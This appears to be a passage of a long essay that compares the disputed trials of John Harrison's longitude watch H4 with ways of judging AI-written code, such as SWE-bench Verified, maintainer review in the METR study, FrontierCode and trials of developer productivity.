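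difference from Portsmouth by H4 = 3 h 54 min 56.6 s

difference by the astronomers = 3 h 54 min 18.2 s

error = 38.4 s fast

Two years earlier, *The History of the Chronometer* (Gould, 1921) had given 43 seconds. All the sets of figures agree to within five seconds, or about a mile.

An error of 39.2 seconds comes to about 9.5 miles at Barbados, which is 13 degrees north. The figure of 9.8 miles in popular accounts is correct only at the equator.

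All these errors depend on the astronomers' longitude for Barbados. *Second Trial of John Harrison's H.4 to the West Indies* (1966), an extract from Humphrey Quill's biography of Harrison, says that nine eclipses timed at Barbados and five at Portsmouth placed the island within 8.77 miles of its true position. The same passage gives the measured difference in longitude as 3 hours 54 minutes 2 seconds, which implies a much smaller error. On a modern map, St Michael's Cathedral in Bridgetown is at about 59 degrees 36.7 minutes west and Portsmouth dockyard is at about 1 degree 6.4 minutes west, a difference of 58 degrees 30.3 minutes, or 3 hours 54 minutes 1 second. The eclipse measurement was therefore accurate to within about a second of time, or a few hundred yards, though choosing a different spot in Portsmouth could change this by a few seconds. An error of 8.77 miles would require a discrepancy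 of 36 seconds, so that figure is probably a mistake.

Gould's longitude, which ends in 18.2 seconds, is then about 17 seconds of time too large, or about four miles. He calls it a mean but does not show the observations behind it. He may have used a different set of observations, because Maskelyne stayed on the island until the end of August and kept observing. With the modern longitude, H4's error increases from 38 seconds to about 55.

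The table shows how this affects the result. The last two rows also leave out the declared rate, using Gould's figure of seven weeks for the length of the test.

| Longitude of Barbados | Rate allowed per day | H4's error | Distance at Barbados |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gould's figure | 1 s gain | 38 s fast | 9 miles |
| Modern map | 1 s gain | 55 s fast | 13 miles |
| Gould's figure | None | 87 s fast | 21 miles |
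| Modern map | None | 104 s fast | 25 miles |

H4 passes in every row. It came within 30 miles at Barbados without the correction for rate, which it had needed at Jamaica. If Gould's longitude is the one the Board's calculators used, the error in the reference value made the watch look more accurate than it was, whereas an observer trying to ruin Harrison would have shifted the longitude the other way.

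William Harrison left for home on 4 June in a merchant ship, the New Elizabeth. When he compared the watch with the clock at Portsmouth, 156 days after the earlier comparison, it was 54 seconds fast by the rule of one second a day. By the temperature table it was 15 seconds slow, less than a tenth of a second a day. Five months is a far harder test than seven weeks, and the smaller error suggests that temperature caused much of the error under the simple rule. But Quill's account notes that officials took no precautions against interference on the way home, so accepting the figure means trusting William.

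### The 1765 Act

The Board met on 9 February 1765 and agreed unanimously that H4 had kept the longitude "considerably within" the tightest limit. It recommended that Harrison receive half of the £20,000 prize when he had explained how the watch worked, and the other half when further timekeepers had performed equally well. He had already received £2,500 after the Jamaica voyage, so the first instalment would be £7,500.

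Parliament made these terms law on 10 May. Lord Barrington argued for the act in the House of Commons, and Cambridge Digital Library holds his notes for the speech. The act, whose long title begins *An Act for explaining and rendering more effectual two Acts*, treats the new conditions as a clarification of the old law. Harrison thought the Board had imposed a new bargain after he had kept his side of the old one.

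Harrison wrote that before the voyage he had asked the Board to add to its instructions a promise of the reward "without further Trouble" if the watch succeeded. Lord Sandwich, then presiding, told Harrison's son William that this would be "mere Tautology", because the instructions already implied it. William sailed on that assurance. According to Harrison, no one told him until after the watch had passed that the Commissioners could demand other trials and conditions. He wanted a court to decide whether they had that power under the law of 1714, but the new Act prevented this.

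Harrison is the only source for the conversation with Sandwich, and the condition that he reveal the watch's design surprised him less than he implied. He had known for two years that the Board wanted to see inside the watch. In February 1763, with the Board's support, he had obtained an Act that would have given him £5,000 for revealing the design to a group of Commissioners. The scheme collapsed because the Commissioners demanded more than he could do, as Sandwich admitted. The condition about additional watches was new. By Gould's account, the 1763 Act had promised the rest of the money after "a second trial or trials", and the voyage to Barbados was a second trial.

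The Board based its case on the phrase "practicable and useful at sea" in the Act of 1714. The Barbados trial had removed the suspicion that H4 was a lucky watch, since the same watch had now succeeded twice, the second time with its rate stated in writing. But the navy could not equip its ships with one watch. Harrison was in his seventies, his design was secret, and no other workman had shown that he could build it. If Harrison had died and H4 had been lost at sea, the public would have spent £20,000 and still had to rely on dead reckoning. This is a strong argument for asking to see the drawings and a fairly strong one for wanting copies. The Board had good reason to think of this in 1762, when it was writing the terms of the second trial, and it should have included the requirement in those terms.

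Harrison answered that critics could call his method impracticable on only three grounds. The first was that no timekeeper could find longitude, but in that case, he said, the Commissioners should not have encouraged him for decades. The second was that other workmen lacked the information to make one. Harrison replied that Thomas Mudge, a leading watchmaker who had seen H4 in pieces, had told the Commons that he could make such watches as well as Harrison could. The third was the price. Harrison thought it would fall to about £100 within a few years, once different workmen made different parts, and perhaps to £70 or £80 with a simpler design, though he admitted that this was only an opinion.

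On 28 May 1765 the Board demanded that Harrison hand over his drawings on oath, dismantle his watch, H4, and carry out experiments to show such things as how he tempered the springs. It also wanted his three earlier timekeepers. Harrison walked out of a meeting, swearing that he would never agree while he had "a drop of English blood in his body". In August he gave way and explained H4, taking it apart over several days before six men named by the Board, three of them watchmakers. Maskelyne, who championed the rival method, also attended. He had become Astronomer Royal, which made him a Commissioner and therefore one of the watch's judges. The Board certified the first half of the reward in October.

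Harrison complained that one of the six described the watch in the newspapers within a month, and that the Board later published his drawings. Gould thought the drawings too obscure for anyone to build from, so publishing them had not made the design available to watchmakers in general. Mudge may still have been right about his own abilities, since he had handled the parts and heard Harrison explain them.

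The condition for the second half was badly drafted because it didn't specify who should make the other timekeepers. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Proposal by the Board of Longitude to pay John Harrison a sum*, an undated document from before August 1765, offers £10,000 once other timekeepers "have been made" and have found longitude within half a degree. Royal Museums Greenwich thinks the purpose was to prove that other makers could do it. Harrison understood it to mean that he had to make them himself, and Gould agrees. On Harrison's reading, the condition could not test what the Board said it wanted to know. He wrote that the new trial would only prove that he, having made one machine, "can make another like it".

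Parliament had not fixed the number of watches or the kind of trial. Harrison says that the Board took seven months to decide on a number and another eleven to propose a test. The test would require him to leave the watches with Maskelyne for ten months and then put them on a ship anchored in the Downs, off the coast of Kent, for two months, with no assurance that the Board would pay him if they passed.

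## The Greenwich test of 1766-67 and the copies at sea

H4 had twice crossed the Atlantic within Parliament's tightest limit, but it did badly in its next trial, at the Greenwich observatory, where it moved only when somebody turned it over. Its results show that real conditions are not always harder than test conditions.

### Ten months in a locked box

In April 1766 the Board resolved that Maskelyne should test H4 at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich. The watch had been locked up at the Admiralty for the previous six months. Maskelyne collected the watch from the Admiralty's Secretary on 5 May, in a box with three seals, according to his diary as quoted by Royal Museums Greenwich. Larcum Kendall, one of the watchmakers who had seen Harrison take H4 apart in 1765, wound it and set it going.

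The box had two locks. The Observatory kept one key, and officers of Greenwich Hospital, a home for old and disabled sailors, took turns holding the other. Each day an officer climbed the hill to help unlock the box. Maskelyne or an assistant then wound the watch and compared it with the transit clock, the pendulum clock used to time the Sun and stars as they crossed the meridian. The astronomers also used these crossings to check the clock, so the test had a far better reference value than the Jamaica trial had in 1762.

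According to Gould, Maskelyne kept changing the watch's position for the first two months. He laid it face up and face down, stood it on edge with XII, III, VI and IX uppermost in turn, and then repeated the series with the watch tilted by 20 degrees. After that he left it lying face up for about eight months, including a January of hard frost. Gould gives ten months, until May 1767, but this must be a slip, because Maskelyne's report, *An account of the going of Mr. John Harrison's watch*, covers only ten months in all, from 6 May 1766 to 4 March 1767.

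H4 gained 1 hour 10 minutes 27.5 seconds over the whole test, or 14.2 seconds a day by Gould's calculation. Maskelyne concluded that nobody could depend on it to keep the longitude within a degree on a six-week voyage to the West Indies. On this verdict, H4 would not have earned even the lowest of the three rewards. He trusted it to within half a degree for a fortnight at most above freezing, and for only a few days in frost. He still thought it a valuable invention if navigators used it with lunar distances, the method in which he himself had an interest.

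### Harrison's objections

Harrison was furious and replied in June 1767 with a sixpenny pamphlet. In another complaint, preserved in the National Maritime Museum's *Sandwich Papers*, he called Maskelyne the man from whom he had "the least reason to expect Candor". Some of his objections are much stronger than others.

Harrison wrote that a watch would never stand on its edge aboard a ship, and he had warned Maskelyne that this one would change its rate in such positions. Maskelyne agreed about ships but said he had used the vertical positions to check Harrison's workmanship, in particular the claim that large and small swings of the balance (the oscillating wheel that regulates a watch) took the same time.

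Turning and tilting H4 slowed it by roughly 13 seconds a day on average. Harrison calculated that the watch gained 16.8 seconds a day while it lay flat, leaving out six days of frost, which comes to about 3,950 seconds in 235 days. Gould's total for the test is about 4,230 seconds, so the watch gained only about 280 seconds, or roughly four a day, during the two months of turning and the six frosty days combined.

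The results at 20 degrees are harder to dismiss than those from the vertical positions. A ship under sail can heel that far, and the sea trials could not show how H4 would behave without William Harrison there to adjust it.

Harrison also objected to the frost, because he had never tried H4 at freezing point and believed that no ship had ever been that cold between decks in any climate yet explored. According to Gould, the Harrisons had adjusted the watch for 42 to 82 degrees Fahrenheit, a reasonable range for a passage to Barbados. But British ships also sailed to cold places, and the Board later discussed sending Harrison's next watches to Hudson's Bay. A captain bound there needed Maskelyne's warning about frost, though that warning was no reason to distrust the watch in the tropics.

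The complaint about heat was better founded. Maskelyne had put the watch in a window seat facing south-east, in a box with one pane of glass in the lid and another in the side. He kept the thermometer in a shady part of the room, where it never rose above 73 degrees. In sunlight the box could have become far hotter, and Gould believed it had gone well over 100. He also suspected that the extreme temperatures had permanently distorted the brass and steel strip that corrected for temperature, which would have affected the watch for months afterwards. He was guessing, but nobody can rule it out because the box had no thermometer. Harrison had told Maskelyne in 1765 that any experiment with heat should warm the watch equally on all sides.

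He then turned to the transit clock. The Board had put two locks on the watch but left the clock entirely to Maskelyne, who, Harrison said, had taken its key away from his assistant Joseph Dymond. Setting the clock back ten seconds would make the watch appear to have gained ten. The Board should have seen this serious gap, since it had already secured the watch and knew that Maskelyne favoured a rival method.

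Maskelyne probably did not take advantage of the gap. Harrison's three older timekeepers were also on trial at Greenwich during part of the test, and the astronomers compared them with the same clock. Any tampering would have produced the same jump in all of them. Harrison also declared the observations of the Sun false because Maskelyne printed them to the hundredth of a second, about twenty times finer than anyone could observe. Gould noticed the same precision in the Observatory's 1777 records of another watch. He explained that the astronomers had corrected the figures afterwards for the clock's own small rate, and that the arithmetic had produced the extra decimals. Something similar probably happened in 1766.

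Harrison's complaint about the witnesses was weaker. He wrote that "not one of those Attestations" by the Hospital's officers appeared in Maskelyne's book. The original certificates survive in *Trials of Harrison's chronometers*, the manuscript volume Maskelyne left to the Observatory. Each day's certificate is signed by Maskelyne or an assistant and by somebody from the Hospital, and the printed account reproduces the certificates' wording. Harrison can have been right only in that the book did not print every certificate separately.

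But the officers' signatures prove only that they were present, so the certificates cannot refute Harrison's charges. He said that some of the officers were so infirm that they could scarcely get up the hill, and that they unlocked the box, sat down until Maskelyne had finished, and locked it again. He claimed that friends of his had seen this. He added that anyone could pick the locks with a crooked nail, and that the officers' lock was out of order on 10 July. An independent observer has to understand what he is watching, and a retired sailor who does not read the clock himself can guard against little more than theft.

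### The six weeks from 6 July

The verdict depends mostly on what allowance Maskelyne should have made for H4's rate. When William Harrison handed the watch over in October 1765, the Board asked him whether it was as fit to find the longitude as before. He said it was, and nobody asked for its rate. The Harrisons had altered the watch for an experiment since the demonstration that August. Harrison says they told friends, members of Parliament and some of the Commissioners that it now gained 18 or 19 seconds a day.

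Maskelyne soon saw that the watch was gaining nearly 20 seconds a day and wrote that this was "not my business to account for". He still concluded from the gain that nobody could take the watch apart and reassemble it without changing its rate. Harrison retorted that the rate depended on putting a single screw back where it came from.

Maskelyne then judged the watch over periods of six weeks. In the first of these with the watch lying flat, from 6 July to 17 August, he compared it directly with true time, as if Harrison had promised that it would gain nothing. One degree of longitude is 240 seconds of time, so the sum runs as follows:

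gain in 42 days = 11 min 50 s = 710 s

uncorrected error = 710 ÷ 240 = 2.96 degrees

daily rate = 710 ÷ 42 = 16.9 s gained

error after correcting at that rate = 0

An error of three degrees is about 178 miles at the equator. Harrison was right that no navigator would use a watch without correcting for its rate.

However, Harrison's error of zero is not evidence that the watch was accurate, because he took the rate from the same six weeks he was correcting. The answer had to be zero however unevenly the watch had run. Maskelyne reported that its rate changed on a few hot days at the beginning of August, in the middle of this period. If it had gained 19 seconds a day for four weeks and 12.7 a day for the last two, the total would still be 710 seconds, but a ship using Harrison's average would have been 15 miles out at the end of the fourth week.

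A fair score needs a rate from before 6 July. The table uses the figures that the two men gave for the earlier period.

| Daily gain allowed for | Error after six weeks | Distance at the equator | Within 30 miles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Maskelyne's method) | 710 s fast | 178 miles | No |
| 16.9 s, from the same six weeks | 0 s | 0 miles | Yes, automatically |
| 18 s, Harrison's lower figure | 46 s slow | 12 miles | Yes |
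| 19 s, Harrison's upper figure | 88 s slow | 22 miles | Yes |
| 20 s, Maskelyne's round figure | 130 s slow | 33 miles | No |

H4 meets the tightest limit on either of Harrison's figures. On Maskelyne's figure, it narrowly misses that limit but is easily within the 40 miles required for the £15,000 reward. The evidence that Harrison had mentioned 18 or 19 seconds before the test is his own statement afterwards. William had sent the Admiralty a written rate before the voyage to Barbados, and a similar letter in 1765 would have prevented this dispute.

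For each later period Maskelyne used the rate from the period before. Harrison ridiculed this, but it is close to what a navigator does when he finds the rate in harbour and then uses it at sea. The method's weakness is that a spell of frost in one period also distorts the rate used for the next. Harrison preferred a single rate throughout, either 16.9 seconds or the 16.8 he got by averaging the whole eight months. Only the 16.9 figure is a real prediction, and only for the months after August.

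It was a good one on average. By Harrison's totals, H4 gained about 16.8 seconds a day from mid-August to early March, again excluding the six days of frost. A difference of a tenth of a second a day causes an error of about a mile in a ship's position after six weeks. But a watch that runs fast in autumn and slow in winter can still have an excellent average, and Maskelyne found that H4 ran much more slowly in January.

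Harrison wrote that H4 had stayed within half a degree in every six-week period of the test, except during the frost and when the watch was in unusual positions. He did not print his calculations, and dared anyone to contradict him. Gould, who admired Harrison but had worked through the Board's papers, came to the same conclusion from Maskelyne's own results.

Harrison was therefore right about the voyage that the Act of 1714 specified, and Maskelyne's verdict on it was much too harsh. Ignoring the rate can't explain his whole verdict, because an uncorrected gain of 17 seconds a day adds up to half a degree of longitude in one week, and he accepted that the watch could stay within half a degree for two. But he mistook a steady gain for unreliability and gave too much weight to conditions outside the range for which Harrison had built the watch. He did find that H4 went wrong in the cold and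 when it was out of level without an attendant, faults that the two voyages to the tropics had not shown.

### Had Harrison picked an easy trial?

Maskelyne also suggested that a prudent man might have wanted to send his watch on two voyages to the West Indies because he expected it to stay within the limits there, whether or not the method "was or could be rendered generally useful". Harrison took this as an accusation that he had schemed to rob the public. He replied that Parliament had chosen the West Indies in 1714, twelve years before he began adapting his clocks to the sea.

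The charge that Harrison picked the trial is wrong, but he did know what it would be, and he adjusted H4 for the temperatures on the route to Barbados. AI developers are in much the same position when they train a model toward a published benchmark. The harm was limited in Harrison's case because ships often made that voyage, and a watch tuned for it was useful to anyone sailing there.

### Kendall's copy on Cook's voyages

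The Board still wanted to know whether anyone but Harrison could make such a watch, so it hired Kendall to copy H4 part for part. Kendall asked for £450, half in advance, and would not guarantee how well the copy would keep time, because he thought Harrison's method of adjusting for temperature was precarious. Meanwhile, the Board told Harrison to make two more watches but would not lend him H4 to work from, because Kendall needed it. Harrison had asked to borrow it for only six or eight months, and pointed out that Kendall was not yet ready to use it.

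Kendall finished the copy, now called K1, in 1769 and delivered it in January 1770 after further adjustment. William Harrison admitted that the workmanship was better than his father's. The copy showed that someone other than the inventor could build the watch, which had been one of the Board's doubts, although Kendall had the original in front of him and personal instruction from the inventor.

Betts, in *John Harrison (1693–1776) and Lt. Cdr Rupert T. Gould R.N. (1890–1948)*, puts the cost of K1 at £500 and calculates that fifty like it would have cost as much as a large warship. Kendall declined to train other workmen. He told the Board that unless someone simplified the mechanism, it would be many years before anyone could make these watches even for £200 each, twice what Harrison had predicted. He then made two simpler watches, for £200 and £100, but neither kept time nearly as well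 as K1.

K1 did well in a trial at Greenwich, and in 1772 it sailed with Captain James Cook in HMS Resolution. The three-year voyage took the ship from tropical heat to the first known crossing of the Antarctic Circle. It tested K1 in much more varied conditions than the passage to Barbados, including the kind of cold that Harrison had thought irrelevant to ships. According to Gould, K1's only fault was that its rate increased slightly but steadily throughout the voyage. Cook was sceptical at first, but eventually wrote that his longitudes could "never be erroneous while we have so good a guide".

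Cook's navigators could catch such a change because they did not rely on K1 alone. *Chronometers, charts, charisma* (Schaffer, 2014) describes how they used dead reckoning for a few days at a time, took a fix with the watch every few weeks, and periodically worked out the longitude from the Moon so they could reset the watch.

Cook's praise is therefore good evidence that K1 was useful on a long voyage, but the voyage could not show how far the watch would have drifted in three years without correction. Maskelyne had also recommended combining a watch with observations of the Moon in 1767, in the same sentence in which he criticized H4. On Cook's next voyage, K1 stopped when dirt lodged in its seconds wheel, and a crew member who had once been a watchmaker's apprentice got it going again.

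### The King's trial and Parliament's money

Harrison and his son finished another watch, H5, in 1770. When Harrison heard that the Board meant to send K1 with Cook, he asked it to send H4 and H5 instead. He offered to stake the rest of his reward on their performance, or to accept any other trial that had definite terms, settled the reward if the watch passed, and was run by men "not already proved partial". The Board refused and would not let H4 leave the country. This was a mistake, because Harrison was at last offering the definite trial that both sides had lacked, and the Board could have compared H4 with its copy, K1, on the same ship.

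Harrison went to George III, who was interested in watches and had a private observatory near Richmond. For the first three days of the trial there, H5 ran wildly, until somebody found a set of powerful magnets in a cupboard beside it. The observers then collected three weeks of comparisons, but William hurt his arm in a fall and they had to start again. Over the next ten weeks, with the King attending the daily comparisons, the watch's total error was 4½ seconds.

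That error is about a mile at the equator, or a fifteenth of a second a day. The result is superb but a poor basis for a certificate, because H5 lay in a quiet building, the maker's son took part, and the King, who hosted the trial, already supported Harrison. The error is also a net total, so gains in some weeks may have cancelled losses in others. Discarding the first three days was reasonable once the magnets were found, but perhaps nobody would have searched the cupboard if the watch had been running well. In November 1772 the Board resolved to disregard any trial except the one it had laid down.

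Harrison petitioned the House of Commons in the spring of 1773, and the prime minister, Lord North, told the House that the King recommended that it consider the petition. The Board called William in and asked whether he would submit two more watches for trial. He replied that one existed and that his father, who was eighty, was in no condition to make another. He refused the trial even when the Board offered to appoint observers he did not object to, because it would take time and money and the reward would still be uncertain.

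Parliament then voted Harrison £8,750. By Gould's reckoning, this made up the £20,000 when added to the £10,000 he had already received and the earlier grants for building his first timekeepers. Betts puts everything Harrison received, including expenses, at £23,065. The money came from Parliament as a bounty, and the Board never certified that he had met the conditions for the second half. In practice, the dispute ended because the King backed Harrison, an old man whom the public thought ill-treated. H4 had passed the test set in 1714, but nobody carried out the further test of 1765 as the Board had planned.

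A year later Parliament rewrote the rules in *An act for the repeal of all former acts concerning the longitude* (Great Britain, 1774). It kept the three limits of error but halved the rewards, making the highest £10,000. A claimant now had to submit two timekeepers of the same construction, which would spend a year at Greenwich and then sail round Great Britain in both directions, with other voyages if the Commissioners wanted them. This time Parliament fixed the number of watches and the form of the trial before anyone applied. The Astronomer Royal, still Maskelyne, would be in charge of the Greenwich part.

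## AI-written code judged by the people who maintain it

Software is a good place to compare a benchmark with a field trial because the same piece of work can go through both. In an open-source project, anyone may read the code and propose a change by sending a pull request, which contains the change and an explanation. A few experienced developers, called maintainers, decide whether to merge the change into the main code in the project's repository. They may have to work with it for years, so they care about more than whether it runs today.

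### How SWE-bench marks a change

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, does not use maintainers to judge AI-written code. Each problem starts from an issue (a report of a fault or a missing feature) that developers on one of 12 Python projects have already resolved. The AI system gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix.

Two sets of automated tests, which the system has not seen, then determine its score. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after a proper fix, so a failure there means the new code has broken something else. The system scores a point only if every test passes.

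Some of the original problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI paid for a review in which three software engineers independently checked each of 1,699 problems. OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, and AI companies then repeatedly quoted their scores on it when announcing models. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, was confident that only 5 to 10 percent of the problems were still faulty.

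That was too optimistic. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent. The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the repair. In one case the tests called a new function named `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Developers write such tests to check their own changes, as OpenAI explained in a later post, and have no reason to allow for someone else's.

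The audit found that about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 percent, were faulty. A system that solved all the other problems but none of these would score about 84 percent. The best published score was already 80.9 percent, so there was very little left to measure.

OpenAI's second reason was that the models had been trained on the answers, since the problems come from public code that AI companies use as training data. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the problem description. Given a fragment of one description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the developers' exact repair. OpenAI published the transcripts as evidence, which Harrison lacked when he accused Maskelyne of working out his longitudes only after he had seen land.

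OpenAI had little to lose by dropping a benchmark on which Anthropic's models had led for most of its history. But the examples are specific enough for anyone to check, and Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

### Maintainers review the changes that passed

The faults OpenAI's audit found made the scores too low, and the leaked answers made them too high. Neither finding shows whether a change that passes the tests is any good. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers that question in a study published in March 2026.

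METR recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects and paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other reviewers rated their work highly. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the automated tests. The changes covered 95 problems and came from five models released between mid-2024 and the autumn of 2025. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes, the original repairs that the projects had merged years before, and did not tell the reviewers which changes were AI-written. The maintainers accepted each change or asked for corrections, as they would in their ordinary work.

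They accepted only 68 percent of the human-written changes, although every one of them was already part of the project. METR treated this as a measure of how strict and how inconsistent the reviewers were, and divided the AI results by it:

adjusted score = share accepted ÷ 0.68

A model with 34 percent of its changes accepted therefore gets an adjusted score of 50 percent. Across the five models, test scores averaged 34.9 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate before this adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it. Those gaps imply the approximate averages in the table. An AI-written change that failed the tests counts as rejected throughout.

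| Result | AI-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the automated tests | 58% | 100% |
| Accepted by the maintainers | 23% | 68% |
| Accepted, after adjustment | 33% | 100% |

METR reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistent reviewing. The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 changes. The true acceptance rate for human work could easily be between 55 and 81 percent, which would put the adjusted AI average between 41 and 28 percent, still far below 58 percent.

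Maintainers rejected some changes because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, and others because they solved the issue but broke code elsewhere. Some changes passed every test but did not fix the issue. These are the most damaging cases for the benchmark, since its tests are supposed to guarantee at least that a repair works.

METR also had the maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, and they found a wrongly rejected change for only one of 27 problems. Wrongful rejection looks far more common in OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing. METR's few cases are not a random sample either, because they came from a pilot and a later check.

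In some ways the review was easier on the AI systems than real life. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, although a project would normally require tests with any change. But the maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks, and the issues were old. One maintainer might also have recognised a human repair from years ago, which would have raised the human score.

### One attempt and small repairs

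METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments from the maintainer, then revises and resubmits the change. METR thought better instructions could probably prevent many of the complaints about style. If most of the rejected changes needed only ten minutes of tidying, the benchmark's scores would be a fair guide to how much work an agent can save.

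The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being acceptable, from 0 to 100 percent. If changes rated at least 80 percent are counted as accepted, the acceptance rate rises from about 23 to 34 percent for AI changes and from 68 to 85 percent for human ones. Near misses therefore account for about 11 of the 35 points between the AI's test scores and its acceptance rate. The rest came from changes that the maintainers thought had much further to go. The reply is partly right, but it explains only about a third of the gap, and finishing a change that is 80 percent of the way there can take longer than getting it that far.

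A trial with several rounds of comments would be closer to ordinary work, but it would measure the agent together with a maintainer who spends time on it. The voyage to Jamaica tested H4 in much the same way, together with William Harrison, who was there to adjust its position. Maintainers have little time, so a project that receives fifty flawed changes a week may be worse off than one that receives none.

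### FrontierCode and the written standard

Parliament stated its limits in miles, so two honest judges could apply them to the same voyage and agree. Maintainers' judgements vary more, as the 15 or so rejected human repairs show. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to fix this by having maintainers write down their standards before any AI system attempts the task.

According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and wrote criteria for correctness, tests, style and staying within the task's scope. Some criteria are blocking, and a change that fails any of these scores zero. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page adds that the grading combines hidden tests with the maintainers' criteria. FrontierCode is still a benchmark, since no maintainer has to decide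 whether to merge the result, but it measures whether a project could use the code much better than tests alone do.

The second generation came out on 27 October 2026. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), its tasks come from 55 percent more repositories and have 43 percent more blocking criteria. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. If a request mentions a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the agent should fix both.

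| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

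A change that clears the blocking criteria can still lose marks on the others, so these percentages are not acceptance rates. Opus 5.5 must have cleared the blocking criteria in at least 45.5 percent of its attempts, but it may have met every criterion in far fewer. The standard is also higher than projects apply in practice. In 80 percent of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because reviewers had found subtle faults in the merged change, so a competent human contributor might well fall short of full marks too.

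Cognition has a commercial interest in these results, because it sells coding agents and SWE-2 is its own model. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), which Cognition published when it launched the model in September, emphasized SWE-2's score of 50 percent on FrontierCode 1.1. Seven weeks later, SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among the eight models in the new comparison. Cognition deserves some credit for publishing that result. SWE-2 still scored about six points higher than Kimi K3, the model Cognition had trained it from, just as it had on the older version, so the training evidently did more than improve its performance on one set of tasks.

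### Has the gap narrowed?

Newer models produce more code that meets a maintainer's standard. On FrontierCode 1.1, Cognition's previous model scored 42 percent, and the best scores in October were close to 55 percent. But there is little evidence on whether the gap has narrowed between the share of code that passes tests and the share that maintainers accept.

METR found that test scores had risen about 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' approval, which would mean the gap was widening. But that result depends on which models are included. With only the models that were the best of their time, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with an error margin several times larger, and for one of the three projects it reverses. The kinds of failure did improve. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many code changes went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality as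 the only complaint, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mostly on quality. The study ends there, in autumn 2025.

FrontierCode scores may be low largely because the tasks are difficult, so comparing them with scores on a benchmark that uses only tests is not a reliable way to measure the gap for 2026. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks with automatic checking, and 53.3 percent on FrontierCode 1.1. But on the harder Terminal-Bench 4, which also relies on automatic checks, it scored 57.9 percent, and SWE-2 scored only 27.3 percent. Measuring the gap would require published test results and maintainers' verdicts for the same changes by current models, like those METR published for older models.

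### Developers with and without AI

A maintainer's approval is one measure of whether AI is useful in software work, and the time a task takes is another. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers on projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, most of them an hour or two long. METR then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without permission to use AI tools.

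Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24 percent. Tasks instead took 19 percent longer when they could use it, with a plausible range of 2 to 39 percent longer. After finishing, the developers still believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster. Fortune reported that the slowdown surprised both the researchers and the developers.

That trial tested the tools of early 2025, so its results are now dated. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and had data on more than 800 tasks when it reported in February 2026. METR (2026) gives a time saving of 18 percent for the returning developers, with a range from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower, and 4 percent for the new developers, with a range from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower. Both ranges include the possibility of no effect.

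METR itself thinks these figures are unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

The trial misses the largest savings if developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves one hour on each of eight tasks and nine hours on each of the other two. The total saving is 26 percent, but if the developer withholds those two tasks, the measured saving is 10 percent. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably drove away more people. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long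 any one task had taken.

The Board of Longitude could compare H4 with dead reckoning on a single voyage because the crew of the Deptford kept up their reckoning while the watch ran. A developer can't write the same change twice without remembering the first attempt, so a trial of AI-written code needs people who are willing to work without the AI tool.

Their reluctance is evidence that they find AI valuable, but the first trial showed how badly developers can misjudge its effect on their speed. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers in the spring of 2026, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's judgement that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before is reasonable, but the trial cannot measure how much faster.

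### Agents at work inside AI companies

The newest measurements come from the AI companies, whose researchers give agents a great deal of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that in October agents completed without help 46 percent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but failed in 75 percent of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

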